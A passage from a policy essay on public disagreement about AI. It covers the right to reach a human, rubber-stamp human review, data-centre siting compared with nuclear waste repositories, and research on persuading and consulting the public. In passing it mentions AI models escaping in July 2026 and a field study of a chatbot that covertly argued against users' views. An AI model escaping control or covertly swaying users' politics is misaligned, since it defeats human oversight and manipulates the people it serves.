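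The price is also likely to rise over time, because as fewer people ask for a human, the company has to spread the cost of keeping staff on duty over fewer calls. Sweden had the same problem when shoppers gave up cash, and in 2021 it began requiring its largest banks to keep cash services within reach of almost everybody. Governments may eventually need to set similar minimum levels for human service, at least for banking, utilities and public benefits.

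Having to wait can also discourage people from asking for a human. A chatbot replies immediately, while AB 1609 allows an appointment on the next business day. A salaried office worker can take that call at her desk, but a warehouse worker may have to miss it or lose part of a break. Companies could remove much of this difference by letting customers choose the time of the call, including customers who work outside business hours.

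### When the human only approves the machine's answer

Quick, free access to a human may still not help customers, because AB 1609 does not require the customer service agent to have the authority to fix anything. A company could comply by hiring agents who only repeat the chatbot's answers.

When software helps make decisions about people, the danger is that the human reviewer will approve whatever it proposes. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims flagged by software over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. In Poland, job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups that determined what help they got. Clerks could overrule the software, but did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. If it misclassified 5 percent of people, the clerks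 corrected at most 12 percent of its mistakes.

Reviewers who rarely overrule the software may be careless, or the software may be accurate. An inspector could test this by slipping cases with known errors into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many they catch. Reviewers who catch only two of twenty provide little protection.

The source of the reviewer's information also matters, because SB 947 lets a manager corroborate a score with the same data that produced it. If a warehouse worker's scanner is broken and the software reports that she has picked too few items, a manager who checks the scanner's log will find the same low number and confirm her dismissal. A colleague's statement or a count of the finished boxes would expose the error, but the law allows such evidence without requiring it.

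Laws also differ in who has to prove what. Once a worker shows that an automated system played a part in a disciplinary decision, SB 947 requires the employer to prove either that it did not rely mainly on the system or that it followed the rules. This protects workers strongly because the employer has the records. The $500 civil penalty is a weaker protection. Leaving aside any damages a court might add, if a proper one-hour check costs $50, skipping it saves the employer money unless it expects to be caught more than one time in ten.

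Colorado's October draft instead presumes that software materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker looked at the output and reached a consistent result. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation, since a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. He has a point, but the draft lets organisations rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. Without a rule like this, an organisation could avoid the law by having somebody approve each result without reviewing it.

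California's automated decision rules show how that might happen. They apply only when software makes a decision without human involvement, so a business can avoid them by having a human in the process. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, that person must understand the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. These requirements are effective only if someone checks that businesses meet them.

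The person affected needs records too. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules by the graduate student Kerry Thornhill, argues that people can't challenge a decision until they can see the grounds for it. It asks organisations to record what reviewers actually considered. For customer service, regulators could use the simpler method of calling companies anonymously and timing the wait.

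### When work or school makes AI unavoidable

A right to refuse does little for people who could be hurt by using it. California's opt-out has an exception for many hiring and admission tools that assess a person's ability without unlawful discrimination. Even without that exception, job applicants might be afraid to opt out. If strong candidates accept the software and a few others refuse, an employer may assume that the refusers expected a low score. The next-strongest candidates then have a reason to accept it too, until only people with firm objections still refuse. California bans retaliation against people who opt out, but an applicant who never gets an interview will struggle to prove retaliation.

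A job applicant who opts out of hiring software at one company may face the same software at the next. Derek Mobley, who is suing the software company Workday for discrimination, says he was turned down for more than 100 jobs at employers that used its hiring platform. Workday denies the claim. When many employers buy the same product, opting out at one of them changes little, so regulators would do better to set requirements for the product itself.

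None of these laws lets an employee refuse to use AI. A general right to refuse would go too far, since an employer could fairly dismiss an accountant who would not use a spreadsheet. A middle course would be to follow American law on religion, which requires employers to accommodate a worker's religious practice unless doing so would impose a substantial burden on the business. Under a similar rule for AI, an illustrator could keep drawing by hand if she met her deadlines, but a call centre would not have to rebuild its systems for one employee.

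Pupils have even less freedom than workers, because the law requires them to attend school. Colorado's statute excludes "classroom personalization" from the decisions it covers, so a child whose lessons are chosen by software has no right to have a human review those choices. Letting localities decide on AI in schools, as the test in the previous section suggests, helps only families that can influence their school or move to another one. Schools that adopt an AI tutor could offer children who opt out the same lesson on paper with a teacher's help, because sending them to the library with a worksheet while everyone else learns fractions would punish them for opting out.

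## Deciding where to build when residents object

Customers who dislike chatbots can ask to speak to a person, but residents can't opt out of a data centre next door. These warehouses of computers run AI models, and a large one can use as much electricity as a town. Neighbours live with the noise, power lines and water use, while the people who use the models may live on another continent.

A national disagreement often turns into a local one because each neighbour of a data centre has more at stake than each user. Suppose a data centre is worth $2 a year to each of ten million users, and costs each of 1,000 nearby households $5,000 a year in noise, traffic and lost property value. The users gain $20 million and the neighbours lose $5 million, so the project looks worth building. But few users would go to a council meeting for the sake of $2, while most neighbours would go to avoid losing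 $5,000.

People's views on AI only partly explain which side they take at that meeting. A neighbour who uses a chatbot every day may oppose the building, while a farmer who detests AI may sell the land for it. In theory, the developer could pay the neighbours their $5 million and leave everyone better off. Governments looking for somewhere to bury nuclear waste have tried both overruling local people and paying them.

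### Nuclear waste in Nevada, Finland and Sweden

Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and most countries with reactors plan to bury it deep underground. The United States chose a site by act of Congress, while Finland and Sweden gave municipalities the right to refuse one.

| | Yucca Mountain, Nevada | Finland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | A 1982 law orders a comparison of several sites | The government sets a timetable in 1983 | The waste company invites municipalities to volunteer in 1992 |
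| Choice of site | Congress drops the other finalists in 1987 | The waste company picks Eurajoki from four candidates in 1999 | The waste company picks Östhammar over Oskarshamn in 2009 |
| Local decision | The governor objects in 2002 and Congress overrides him | The council accepts by 20 votes to 7 in 2000 | The council accepts by 38 votes to 7 in 2020 |
| National approval | 2002 | 2001, by 159 votes to 3 in Parliament | 2022 |
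| Outcome | Congress stops funding the project in 2011 | Construction licence in 2015, application to operate in 2021 | Construction begins in 2025 |

The other American finalists in 1987 were in Texas and Washington state, then the home states of the Speaker of the House and the majority leader. Nevadans called the law that chose Yucca Mountain the "Screw Nevada" law. It offered the state $10 million a year, rising to $20 million once waste arrived, if Nevada gave up its right to object. Nevada refused the money and fought the project for more than two decades. The government spent about $15 billion on Yucca Mountain and has since paid power companies more than $10 billion in damages for failing to collect their waste.

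Sweden also began badly. After residents protested against test drilling in the 1980s, the company, SKB, decided to work only where it was welcome. Voters in two northern municipalities, Storuman and Malå, turned it down in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left both. Accepting those refusals delayed SKB by several years but made its promise to the remaining candidates believable.

The right to refuse explains at most part of the difference. Eurajoki and Östhammar already had nuclear power stations, so many residents knew the industry as an employer. Nevada had no reactors, but the federal government had tested nuclear weapons there for four decades, often while assuring people downwind that they were safe. The Western Shoshone also claim the land at Yucca Mountain. Finnish and Swedish municipalities have strong powers over land use in general, and people in both countries tend to trust public authorities.

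Officials in Nye County, Nevada, where Yucca Mountain lies, supported the proposed nuclear waste repository, while much of the opposition came from the state government and from Las Vegas, about 100 miles away. If the county rather than the state had held the right to refuse, the repository might have gone ahead. Swedish law lets the national government override a municipality in exceptional cases, but the government did not have to do so for Sweden's own repository.

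### When the Swiss offered money

In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed 305 residents of Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that was a candidate for a nuclear waste repository. When asked whether they would accept the repository, 50.8 percent said yes. The economists then asked the same people whether they would accept it if parliament also paid every resident between 2,500 and 7,500 francs a year. Acceptance fell to 24.6 percent, so at least half of those who had first said yes changed their answer.

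Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997) that payment crowded out a sense of civic duty. A resident might feel obliged to accept the repository because the waste has to go somewhere, but no longer feel that obligation once the government offers to pay for her consent.

The argument can be written as a sum. Suppose a resident expects the repository to do her harm worth 3,000 francs a year, and her sense of duty is worth 4,000 to her. She accepts, because

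4,000 − 3,000 = +1,000

Now the government offers 2,500 francs, and her sense of duty disappears:

0 + 2,500 − 3,000 = −500

In the study, the size of the offer made no significant difference to whether residents accepted. When the researchers raised the offer for people who had refused, only one changed their mind. Residents do not seem to have been weighing the money against the drawbacks, since 5,000 francs should then have won over more of them. They may have regarded the offer as a bribe, much as people with protected values refuse to put a price on certain things.

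Critics have other explanations. A large payment might make people suspect the repository is more dangerous than they had thought. Few respondents said they had drawn that conclusion, though people don't always know why they change their minds. Others may have refused in the hope of a better deal. Nobody actually received any money, and the order of the questions could also matter, since everyone heard the unpaid version first and might have taken the second question as a test of their principles.

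Later events in Wolfenschiessen complicate the finding. In 1994, after negotiations over compensation, the village's voters accepted the project. Voters in the surrounding canton of Nidwalden blocked it in 1995, with 52 percent against, and again in 2002, with 57.5 percent. Parliament then took the veto away from the cantons, leaving only the possibility of a national referendum.

Later research suggests that the form of compensation matters. In a survey about Yucca Mountain, Howard Kunreuther and colleagues found that offering Nevadans tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year did not make them more willing to accept the repository. But Hank Jenkins-Smith and colleagues (2011) found that Americans were more supportive of a hypothetical repository if it came with a research laboratory. Carol Mansfield and colleagues (2002) found that people often preferred public goods to cash as compensation for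 a local harm. Payment does not always make people less willing to help, either. A 2013 review by Nicola Lacetera and colleagues found that nearly all the rewards tried in real blood drives increased donations.

Shortly before SKB chose between them in 2009, the Swedish municipalities of Östhammar and Oskarshamn agreed with the nuclear industry on a package of local investments worth up to 2 billion kronor. Three-quarters of it would go to the municipality that did not get the repository, since the other would get the jobs, and this split made it hard to call the money a bribe.

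### Data centres on the ballot

Many American towns refused data centres in 2026. Unlike nuclear waste, which already exists and has to go somewhere, a data centre that a town refuses may never be built.

On 3 November, voters favoured limiting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to a count by Ballotpedia, a non-profit that tracks American elections (Bonatesta, 2026).

| What voters did on 3 November | Measures |
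|---|---|
| Approved full or partial bans | 17 |
| Approved six-month moratoriums | 3 |
| Approved zoning rules, voter-approval requirements or financial guarantees | 5 |
| Approved non-binding statements of opposition | 2 |
| Defeated non-binding statements of support | 7 |
| Defeated rezoning, land-use changes or negotiating terms that would have helped a data centre | 6 |
| Defeated an extra review requirement | 1 |

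The result is lopsided, but it doesn't measure national opinion. Twenty-one of the 41 measures were in Ohio and seven in Illinois, and such measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents have already organised. Nine were non-binding.

Other counts differ. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Like being hit between the eyes with a sledgehammer’*, counted 45 measures. A tracker by Redbud Consulting, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes only questions specifically about data centres, while Ballotpedia also includes one about large industrial projects in general. The number of states also varies. Merino (2026), in *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash*, put it at eight before the election. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot*, put it at 13 afterwards. Bonatesta's breakdown covers ten. Ruddock links to Ballotpedia's list for the whole of 2026,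 which probably explains her higher figure.

In 2026, up to 13 November, voters decided 47 measures related to data centres and favoured limits in 46 (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, decided two more on 1 December, approving up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). Voters had then favoured limits in 46 of 49 measures, with Hollis, Maine, and Mandan, North Dakota, due to vote later in December.

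The one exception in November was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 940 people, where voters rejected the extra review requirement by 325 votes to 105. But *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026) explains that the measure would not have affected the data centre already planned there. The mayor objected that it would burden other businesses and cost too much for a small city. The measure's supporters blamed an opposing campaign for the defeat, according to *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (Minot Daily News, 2026).

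Clarksville voted on whether the city could issue the bonds and accept agreed payments in place of taxes. The vote did not decide whether to build either, as construction had started earlier in the year. So neither town gives much evidence that residents will welcome a data centre if asked before work begins.

### Opposition in both parties

Ruddock describes a bipartisan campaign in Ohio. In July, the Republican town supervisor of Brookhaven, on Long Island, was preparing an 18-month moratorium. The issue helped unseat incumbents in some Minnesota towns (MPR News, *Data center backlash ousts incumbents in some Minnesota towns*, 2026).

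Candidates for higher office split more along party lines. Ruddock's list of winners who called for a pause includes the Democratic governors-elect of Texas, Georgia and Maine. New York's Republican candidate for governor, Bruce Blakeman, opposed a statewide moratorium and wanted each community to decide for itself. If national politicians keep dividing in this way, voters may follow, even though many of them now agree.

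### What New York paused

New York imposed the first statewide moratorium, but it did so by executive order, and the order stops less than "moratorium" implies.

On 4 June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year pause on state permits for new data centres with a peak demand of 20 megawatts or more. The vote was 44 to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign the bill. On 14 July she instead issued Executive Order 62, which applies to data centres of 50 megawatts or more.

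As the law firm Davis Polk explains in *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026), the order suspends only discretionary permits from the state's environmental department. It does not affect local permits, and it exempts data centres used mainly for research, education, medical care or manufacturing. Projects whose applications were complete before 14 July can continue. The governor described the pause as lasting about a year, but Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026) points out that the order has no fixed end date and lasts until a state agency finishes an environmental study.

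The New York bill had not yet reached the governor on 2 December, when lawmakers rallied for her to sign it (Dalban, 2026, *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far*). Until she signs it, the state's data center moratorium depends on an order that a governor can withdraw. Maine's governor vetoed a state moratorium, and MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation, links that veto to the rise in local ballot measures.

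### What residents object to

A council that wants to answer its residents has to know which of several objections they hold, because the remedies differ.

Electricity bills are the easiest to analyse. Suppose a utility spends $40 million a year on new lines and power stations for a data centre that will use a fifth of its electricity. If it divides the cost among all its customers according to use, the other customers pay four-fifths, or $32 million. Split evenly among 400,000 households, that is $80 a year each. If the utility charges the data centre the full cost, the other customers pay nothing extra, and their bills could fall if the data centre also helps to pay for existing lines. New Jersey passed a law in July 2026 that creates a separate rate-setting process for data centres, according to an Earthjustice release (readMedia, *Governor Hochul*, 2026).

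The effects on water and land depend more on the place. Evaporating water to cool a data centre matters more in a dry county than beside a large river. In Grove City, Ohio, voters now have to approve any development that uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day, 20 megawatts of electricity or 50 acres of land. In Harwood, the city had rezoned 320 acres of farmland for its data centre, and residents worried about noise, traffic and the loss of the town's character as well as bills and water.

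Tax breaks anger some people who would not otherwise mind a data centre. Ruddock cites an estimate that Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres will cost close to $3.3 billion, and quotes a local organiser who contrasts this with the closure of rural schools.

Residents often distrust a project because of how they found out about it. Mike Swartz, who campaigned for the Harwood measure, told reporters that the speed of the original project had "blindsided" people.

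Finally, some people object to AI itself, and would oppose a data centre even if it were silent and lowered their bills. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) includes AI's economic effects among voters' concerns, alongside energy bills, land use and local control.

There is little survey evidence on how much each motive matters. An AP-NORC poll reported in PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) found that Americans had become more concerned about AI's environmental impact over the past year. The Annenberg surveys are more informative. They found that local opposition to data centres rose while views of AI's impact on the country barely changed, so growing dislike of AI cannot explain much of the increase. Dislike of AI may still explain some of the opposition that already existed.

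A pollster could separate residents' reasons for objecting to a data center by describing the same building to everyone and randomly varying a few details: whether it trains AI models or stores hospital records, who pays for the power lines, and whether the company gets a tax break. If opposition barely falls when the building stores hospital records, residents mainly object to the building. If it falls sharply, they mainly object to its use for AI, and a council will not satisfy them by negotiating over local effects such as water use.

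### Whether refusing data centres makes AI safer

Some people who fear advanced AI welcome these votes as a way to slow its development. Their argument is serious, because training the most capable models takes enormous computing power. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* warns that successful restrictions could substantially affect AI capacity. Engelfried's *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (2026) cites research by Data Center Watch finding that community opposition stalled or defeated more than $150 billion in projects in 2025.

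That total combines delays and cancellations, and it cannot show whether developers built elsewhere. A local refusal could affect a frontier developer in any of three ways.

A local refusal could slow the developer down if no other site with enough power is available in time. This is most likely when many places refuse at once. New York alone had pending requests for nearly 12 gigawatts of data centre power in May 2026, though companies do not build everything they ask for.

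Refusing a project could move it elsewhere. Blakeman, who complains that a moratorium makes New York less competitive, assumes that developers will go to other states, but they could also go abroad. If they went to a country without a testing rule, the refusal would make the world slightly less safe.

Having to move a project might only raise its cost. Suppose land, buildings and power make up 30 percent of the cost, chips make up most of the rest, and moving adds 10 percent to the site costs. The whole project would then cost 3 percent more, which a company racing its rivals would probably pay.

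Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and the balance may change as suitable sites run out. But even a refusal that slows AI doesn't single out dangerous systems. The proposed moratorium in Hollis would cover any new data centre with at least 2,500 square feet of computing space, which is about the size of a large house and far too small to train a frontier model. Such a ban may block a bank's servers, but it wouldn't stop a developer from using existing data centres to run a model that had failed a safety test.

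Size limits could also make AI harder to supervise. Davis Polk advises clients to consider whether they can restructure a project to fall below New York's 50-megawatt threshold. If developers spread their computing over many smaller sites to avoid such limits, inspectors would have more places to watch.

The votes might still help indirectly. A delay gives lawmakers time to write the testing rule, and a politician who has seen colleagues lose their seats may take AI more seriously. But a politician who concludes that voters are angry about electricity bills will address those instead. People who want frontier models tested should campaign for testing, and judge a data centre by its local effects.

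### A procedure for choosing a site

The nuclear cases suggest how a government could handle these disputes, though the approach would need some changes because these buildings can usually go somewhere else. Each step involves a choice that the government should make before a particular project makes it controversial.

1. **Disclose the project early.** Residents should learn who the developer is, what the building is for, and how much power and water it needs before the council rezones any land. Developers often ask officials to keep this secret, because land prices rise once people know. A council could allow a short period of secrecy while the company secures an option to buy, as long as it takes no decision during that time.

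2. **Decide who may refuse, and until when.** A municipality is the natural choice for noise and land use, but a shared river or electricity network affects people outside it, so the state should set rules for those. Wolfenschiessen and Nye County show how much depends on where the boundary lies. The municipality should be able to refuse until it has seen the final plans, as Östhammar could, and a company that hears no should leave, as SKB did. A state override makes more sense for waste that already exists than for a data centre with other possible sites.

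3. **Agree on benefits that someone can enforce.** The council should first establish whether residents will consider the project at all, since an early offer of cash can look like a bribe. Shared benefits, such as a school or a better power line, seem safer than individual payments. New York's order requires a state agency to publish a framework for such agreements, covering local hiring, infrastructure and a community fund. Promises about jobs and bills should carry penalties, and the developer should post a guarantee in case it leaves early and other customers inherit the cost of its power lines. Voters in Perry, Ohio, approved a requirement of this kind for large data centres that seek certain tax incentives.

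4. **Pay for monitoring that the developer does not control.** Swedish municipalities used money from the national nuclear waste fund to hire their own experts. When the US government planned a repository for military waste in New Mexico, which opened in 1999, it paid for an independent group of scientists to check the work on the state's behalf. For a data centre, monitors could publish water use, noise and generator emissions every month. They need the power to order a reduction, or residents will only have better records of the nuisance.

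A right to refuse could concentrate data centres in poor towns that cannot afford to turn down the money. State minimum standards on noise, water and electricity costs would help, because towns could not then waive these protections to attract developers. Towns may bargain over what happens within their boundaries, but the testing rule should not be negotiable, because a town has no right to accept a dangerous model on everyone else's behalf in exchange for a local benefit such as a new school.

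## Consulting and informing people who disagree

A town can vote to keep out a data centre but cannot opt out of the testing rule. People who dislike the rule will have to live with it, so the government owes them an explanation and perhaps a say in its contents.

Officials tend to use "consultation" for three different aims: giving people facts, such as what happened when OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026; persuading more people to support the rule; and sharing the decision with people outside government. A factual leaflet succeeds if readers can describe the rule correctly afterwards, even if they oppose it as much as before. To learn whether a campaign changes minds, a government has to compare people who saw it with similar people who did not. A government has shared a decision only if the participants could have changed it.

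### Why facts rarely close a division

Many people never see the information a government publishes. The review *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* describes how people look for claims that fit their beliefs and avoid the rest, which social media makes easier. When they see an unwelcome fact they can't refute, they may give it little weight. An enthusiast can accept every detail of the attack on Hugging Face and still think new medicines matter more.

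Information can also persuade people without narrowing the gap between them. Suppose 70 percent of rejecters and 40 percent of enthusiasts support the testing rule, and a leaflet raises support by five points in each group. Support is now 75 and 45 percent, and the gap is still 30 points.

Five points is about the usual effect of an opinion article or a video, according to Coppock (2021), in *Persuasion in Parallel*. After ten days, a third to a half of the effect remains. If three in ten people read the leaflet and 40 percent of its effect lasts, national support rises by

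5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.6 points

That could matter in a close vote, but it won't end the argument.

### Whether evidence drives people apart

The theory of cultural cognition predicts that information can push groups further apart. Other researchers have described a "backfire effect", in which a correction makes people hold a false belief more firmly. If either effect were common, officials might do better to say nothing.

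Coppock, a political scientist, repeated or reanalysed a long series of randomized experiments and found no case in which the same information moved opposed groups in opposite directions. In one, some participants read a newspaper article by Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax, and then all participants rated the idea from 1 to 7. Among 860 Americans recruited online, the article raised support by 1.13 points among Republicans and 0.54 among Democrats. Among 518 policy professionals, it raised support by 0.52 points among Republicans and 0.29 among Democrats, although the change among Democrats could be due to chance.

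Coppock calls this persuasion in parallel and thinks differences in how far each group moves seldom matter politically. A planner might disagree, because the parties in the online sample started a little over one point apart and Republicans moved 0.59 points more than Democrats. The article persuaded both sides but widened the gap between them by roughly half.

The best-known finding of backfire did not replicate. In 2005, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tried to correct the belief that weapons of mass destruction had been found in Iraq, and conservatives came to believe it more. *Processing political misinformation* recounts that when they tried again in 2006, conservatives accepted the correction. Backfire did not occur in that paper's own two experiments either. Coppock cites a book by Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood, who tested more than fifty corrections and found no backfire in any of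 them.

*Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) concludes that later research and media coverage exaggerated the original finding of backfire effects, and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. But corrections seldom remove a false claim's influence completely. *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* notes that people often keep using a false claim in their reasoning after seeing it corrected.

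So the general claim that evidence polarizes people is wrong, but some narrower claims hold. Coppock's argument covers facts and arguments that favour one side. It doesn't cover group cues, which tell people where their party or group stands and can divide them. In experiments on COVID-19 booster shots, Baxter-King (2025) found that some endorsements polarized people by party, while others had no effect or put people off. When information had any effect, it moved both parties in the same direction.

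This also makes Coppock's disagreement with Kahan smaller than it looks. Kahan's HPV vaccine experiment varied the speaker, and a speaker with recognisable values is a group cue. His nanotechnology experiment is harder to reconcile with Coppock's results, because balanced information alone seemed to divide the groups. It is one study against dozens, but it concerned an unfamiliar technology. Frontier testing is also unfamiliar to most people, so a government should still test its leaflet before sending it to everyone.

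Coppock's critics doubt that his experiments resemble politics. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), Eunji Kim points out that most persuasive messages in today's media contain group cues, and John Sides points out that the parties' opinions on many issues have moved apart over the years. Andrew Little sees no contradiction between this divergence and Coppock's results, since partisans may be getting different information. All three could be right, because people may respond sensibly to what they read and still drift apart if they read different things.

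Nyhan therefore recommends paying more attention to the politicians and media outlets that link false claims to group identities. For the testing rule, spending an hour with a sceptical senator could be more useful than producing another leaflet.

### Experiments with messages about AI

In May 2024, American researchers tested how much a single article can change opinions of AI. They gave 829 people a mock news article about its benefits and 877 people one about its risks, each a little over 400 words long. Another 1,330 people read only a short definition. Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales.

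The article about risks lowered readers' expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care and other areas of life by an average of 0.80 points, while the article about benefits raised them by only 0.40 points. Support for federal regulation rose by 0.21 points among people who read about risks and did not fall significantly among those who read about benefits. Praising AI may therefore do little to reduce support for the testing rule, although optimistic messages did reduce support for regulation in another experiment, on AI's environmental effects.

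One weakness of the comparison is that the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, while people in the control group had no article to skip. The remaining readers may have been more patient or more interested in AI than the control group. The researchers also measured opinions straight away. If the effect on views about regulation faded at the usual rate Coppock reports, about 0.1 points or less would remain after ten days.

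Shorter messages have less effect on opinion. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues tested one-sentence descriptions of AI with pictures. Support for developing AI was 59 percent among people shown a hopeful description, 55 percent among those shown a frightening one and 58 percent among those shown neither.

Campaigners disagree about whether to talk about human extinction or more immediate harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages from a list of 18 and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction came last.

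This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether any of them works. A message can finish last of 18 and still persuade people. People may also choose a message without acting on it. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Extinction also came last in a British trial reported by the research group Social Change Lab in March 2026. Researchers randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms and used an index to score their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Job losses did much worse than in the American ranking, so campaigners should be cautious about assuming that a message that does well in one country, or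 under one method, will do well in another.

Critics also say that extinction warnings distract people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five headlines about catastrophe, others saw headlines about present harms or benefits, and a control group saw none. On a five-point scale, the catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the second experiment, those headlines seemed to make people rate present harms as less serious, by 0.42 points out of ten, but the larger third experiment did not repeat this result. Participants remained more worried about present harms throughout.

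The test most relevant to the testing rule is also one of the least rigorous. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned dials to show their reactions to a script. In the first round, the script quoted warnings about AI from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. In the second round, the firm replaced the warnings with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had never heard. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that catastrophic risk then seemed plausible to people who had dismissed it as conjecture.

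Engagious reports no sample size or effect size, and it changed other parts of the script at the same time, so the Hugging Face story may not explain the whole result. The differences between the groups are still useful. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that government could enforce them. An official could address both groups by describing exactly what testers would do and what would happen to a developer that cheats.

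All of these participants had agreed to read or listen. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people that tested a chatbot that quietly argued against each user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The paper found little effect and suggests that survey experiments probably overstate how far chatbots can persuade people in everyday use. Advertisements and leaflets have a similar problem, because people can ignore them.

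### Different messages for different groups

If conservatives and liberals respond to different arguments, a government will be tempted to make a different argument to each. Dietram Scheufele, who studies science communication, recommends fitting a message to the audience's values. In the European Science-Media Hub's *Interview with Prof Dietram A. Scheufele on the challenges of science communication* (2026), he says that American conservatives increasingly talk about "energy independence" instead of climate change, and that both framings lead to identical policies.

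People who are persuaded to support a policy for a different reason may not want the same policy. Someone who supports clean energy for the sake of energy independence could also want more oil wells. An official might tell people who worry about China that a testing rule will keep American AI ahead. Some of them would then expect the government to excuse American developers from any test that slows them down, which is not the rule the official proposed.

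Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns that start with jobs or children will turn anger about everyday harms into demand for measures against severe ones. But testing models for dangerous capabilities will not save a bookkeeper's job. If she signs a petition because she fears losing it, and the campaign then celebrates a law on frontier testing, she has reason to feel used. Experiments by Hoes and Gilardi suggest that campaigners can talk about both kinds of harm and say which measure addresses each.

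Officials can honestly open with different points for different groups, just as a doctor may talk to one patient about pain and to another about returning to work while recommending the same operation to both. It becomes dishonest when the promises conflict, for example when officials tell enthusiasts that almost every model will pass the tests and tell rejecters that the tests will stop most models. A simple safeguard is to publish every version of the message on one page, labelled with its intended group. Officials should rewrite any messages they would be embarrassed to publish this way.

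### Britain's "GM Nation?" debate

The British government paid for a national debate called "GM Nation?" before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops commercially. An independent board ran the debate in June and July 2003. There were six regional meetings, and then councils, campaign groups and local societies held several hundred of their own. Anyone could attend a meeting or fill in a questionnaire on paper or online.

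About 37,000 people responded to a British consultation on genetically modified crops and food. More than half said they never wanted to see modified crops grown in Britain, and only 8 percent were happy to eat modified food. In a separate survey of the general public soon afterwards, a little over a third opposed modified food, and about four in ten neither supported nor opposed it.

Few people without strong views attend open meetings, so the audience can be very unrepresentative of the public. In a town of 10,000 adults that matched American opinion in the October 2026 ABC poll, 1,700 would call AI extremely bad for society and 200 would call it extremely good. If 5 percent of each group and 0.5 percent of everyone else attended a meeting, the audience would include 85 strong opponents, 10 strong supporters and about 40 others. Strong opponents would make up 63 percent of the audience,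 compared with 17 percent of the town's adults.

The board had expected something like this, so it also recruited 77 people who were not already involved in the issue. They met in ten small groups, spent two weeks learning about modified crops on their own, and then met again. They were more willing than the questionnaire respondents to see benefits, for instance in medicine or for poor countries, but they too grew more worried about the risks as they learned. The open meetings had exaggerated how many people were firmly opposed, but the public's unease was real. With only 77 people and no comparison group, nobody can tell whether the change came from the facts or from campaign material that people came across.

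The timetable undermined the debate. The government published its scientific review three days after the debate closed, and the results of large field trials came out in October. Participants therefore argued without the evidence ministers would use. EU law also limited what Britain could do, because a country needed evidence of harm to ban an approved crop.

In March 2004 the government published its reply, which rejected a general ban, promised to judge each crop separately, and agreed in principle to one genetically modified maize under strict conditions. Opponents felt ignored. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it, saying the conditions made it uneconomic. Ministers could fairly say they had listened to the call for caution, but they had never told participants which parts of the decision the debate could change.

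### Assemblies and deliberative polls on AI

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery who study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. A deliberative poll also uses a sample of the public, but its organisers survey people before and after the discussion to see how opinions change. Governments and companies have tried both approaches on AI.

| | "GM Nation?", 2003 | Taiwan's assembly, 2024 | Meta's forum, 2023–24 |
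|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Growing modified crops | Fraud and false information online, including AI fakes | How chatbots should behave |
| Participants | Anyone who came, plus 77 recruits | About 450 people | 1,545 people in four countries |
| Selection | Open meetings, with separate recruited groups | Texts to 200,000 random phone numbers, then a balanced sample of volunteers | Samples recruited to resemble each country's public |
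| Views at the end | Recruits more worried | Over 85 percent agreed on stronger duties for platforms | Somewhat more favourable to AI |
| Duty to act | A written reply | None, but the ministry was preparing a law | None |

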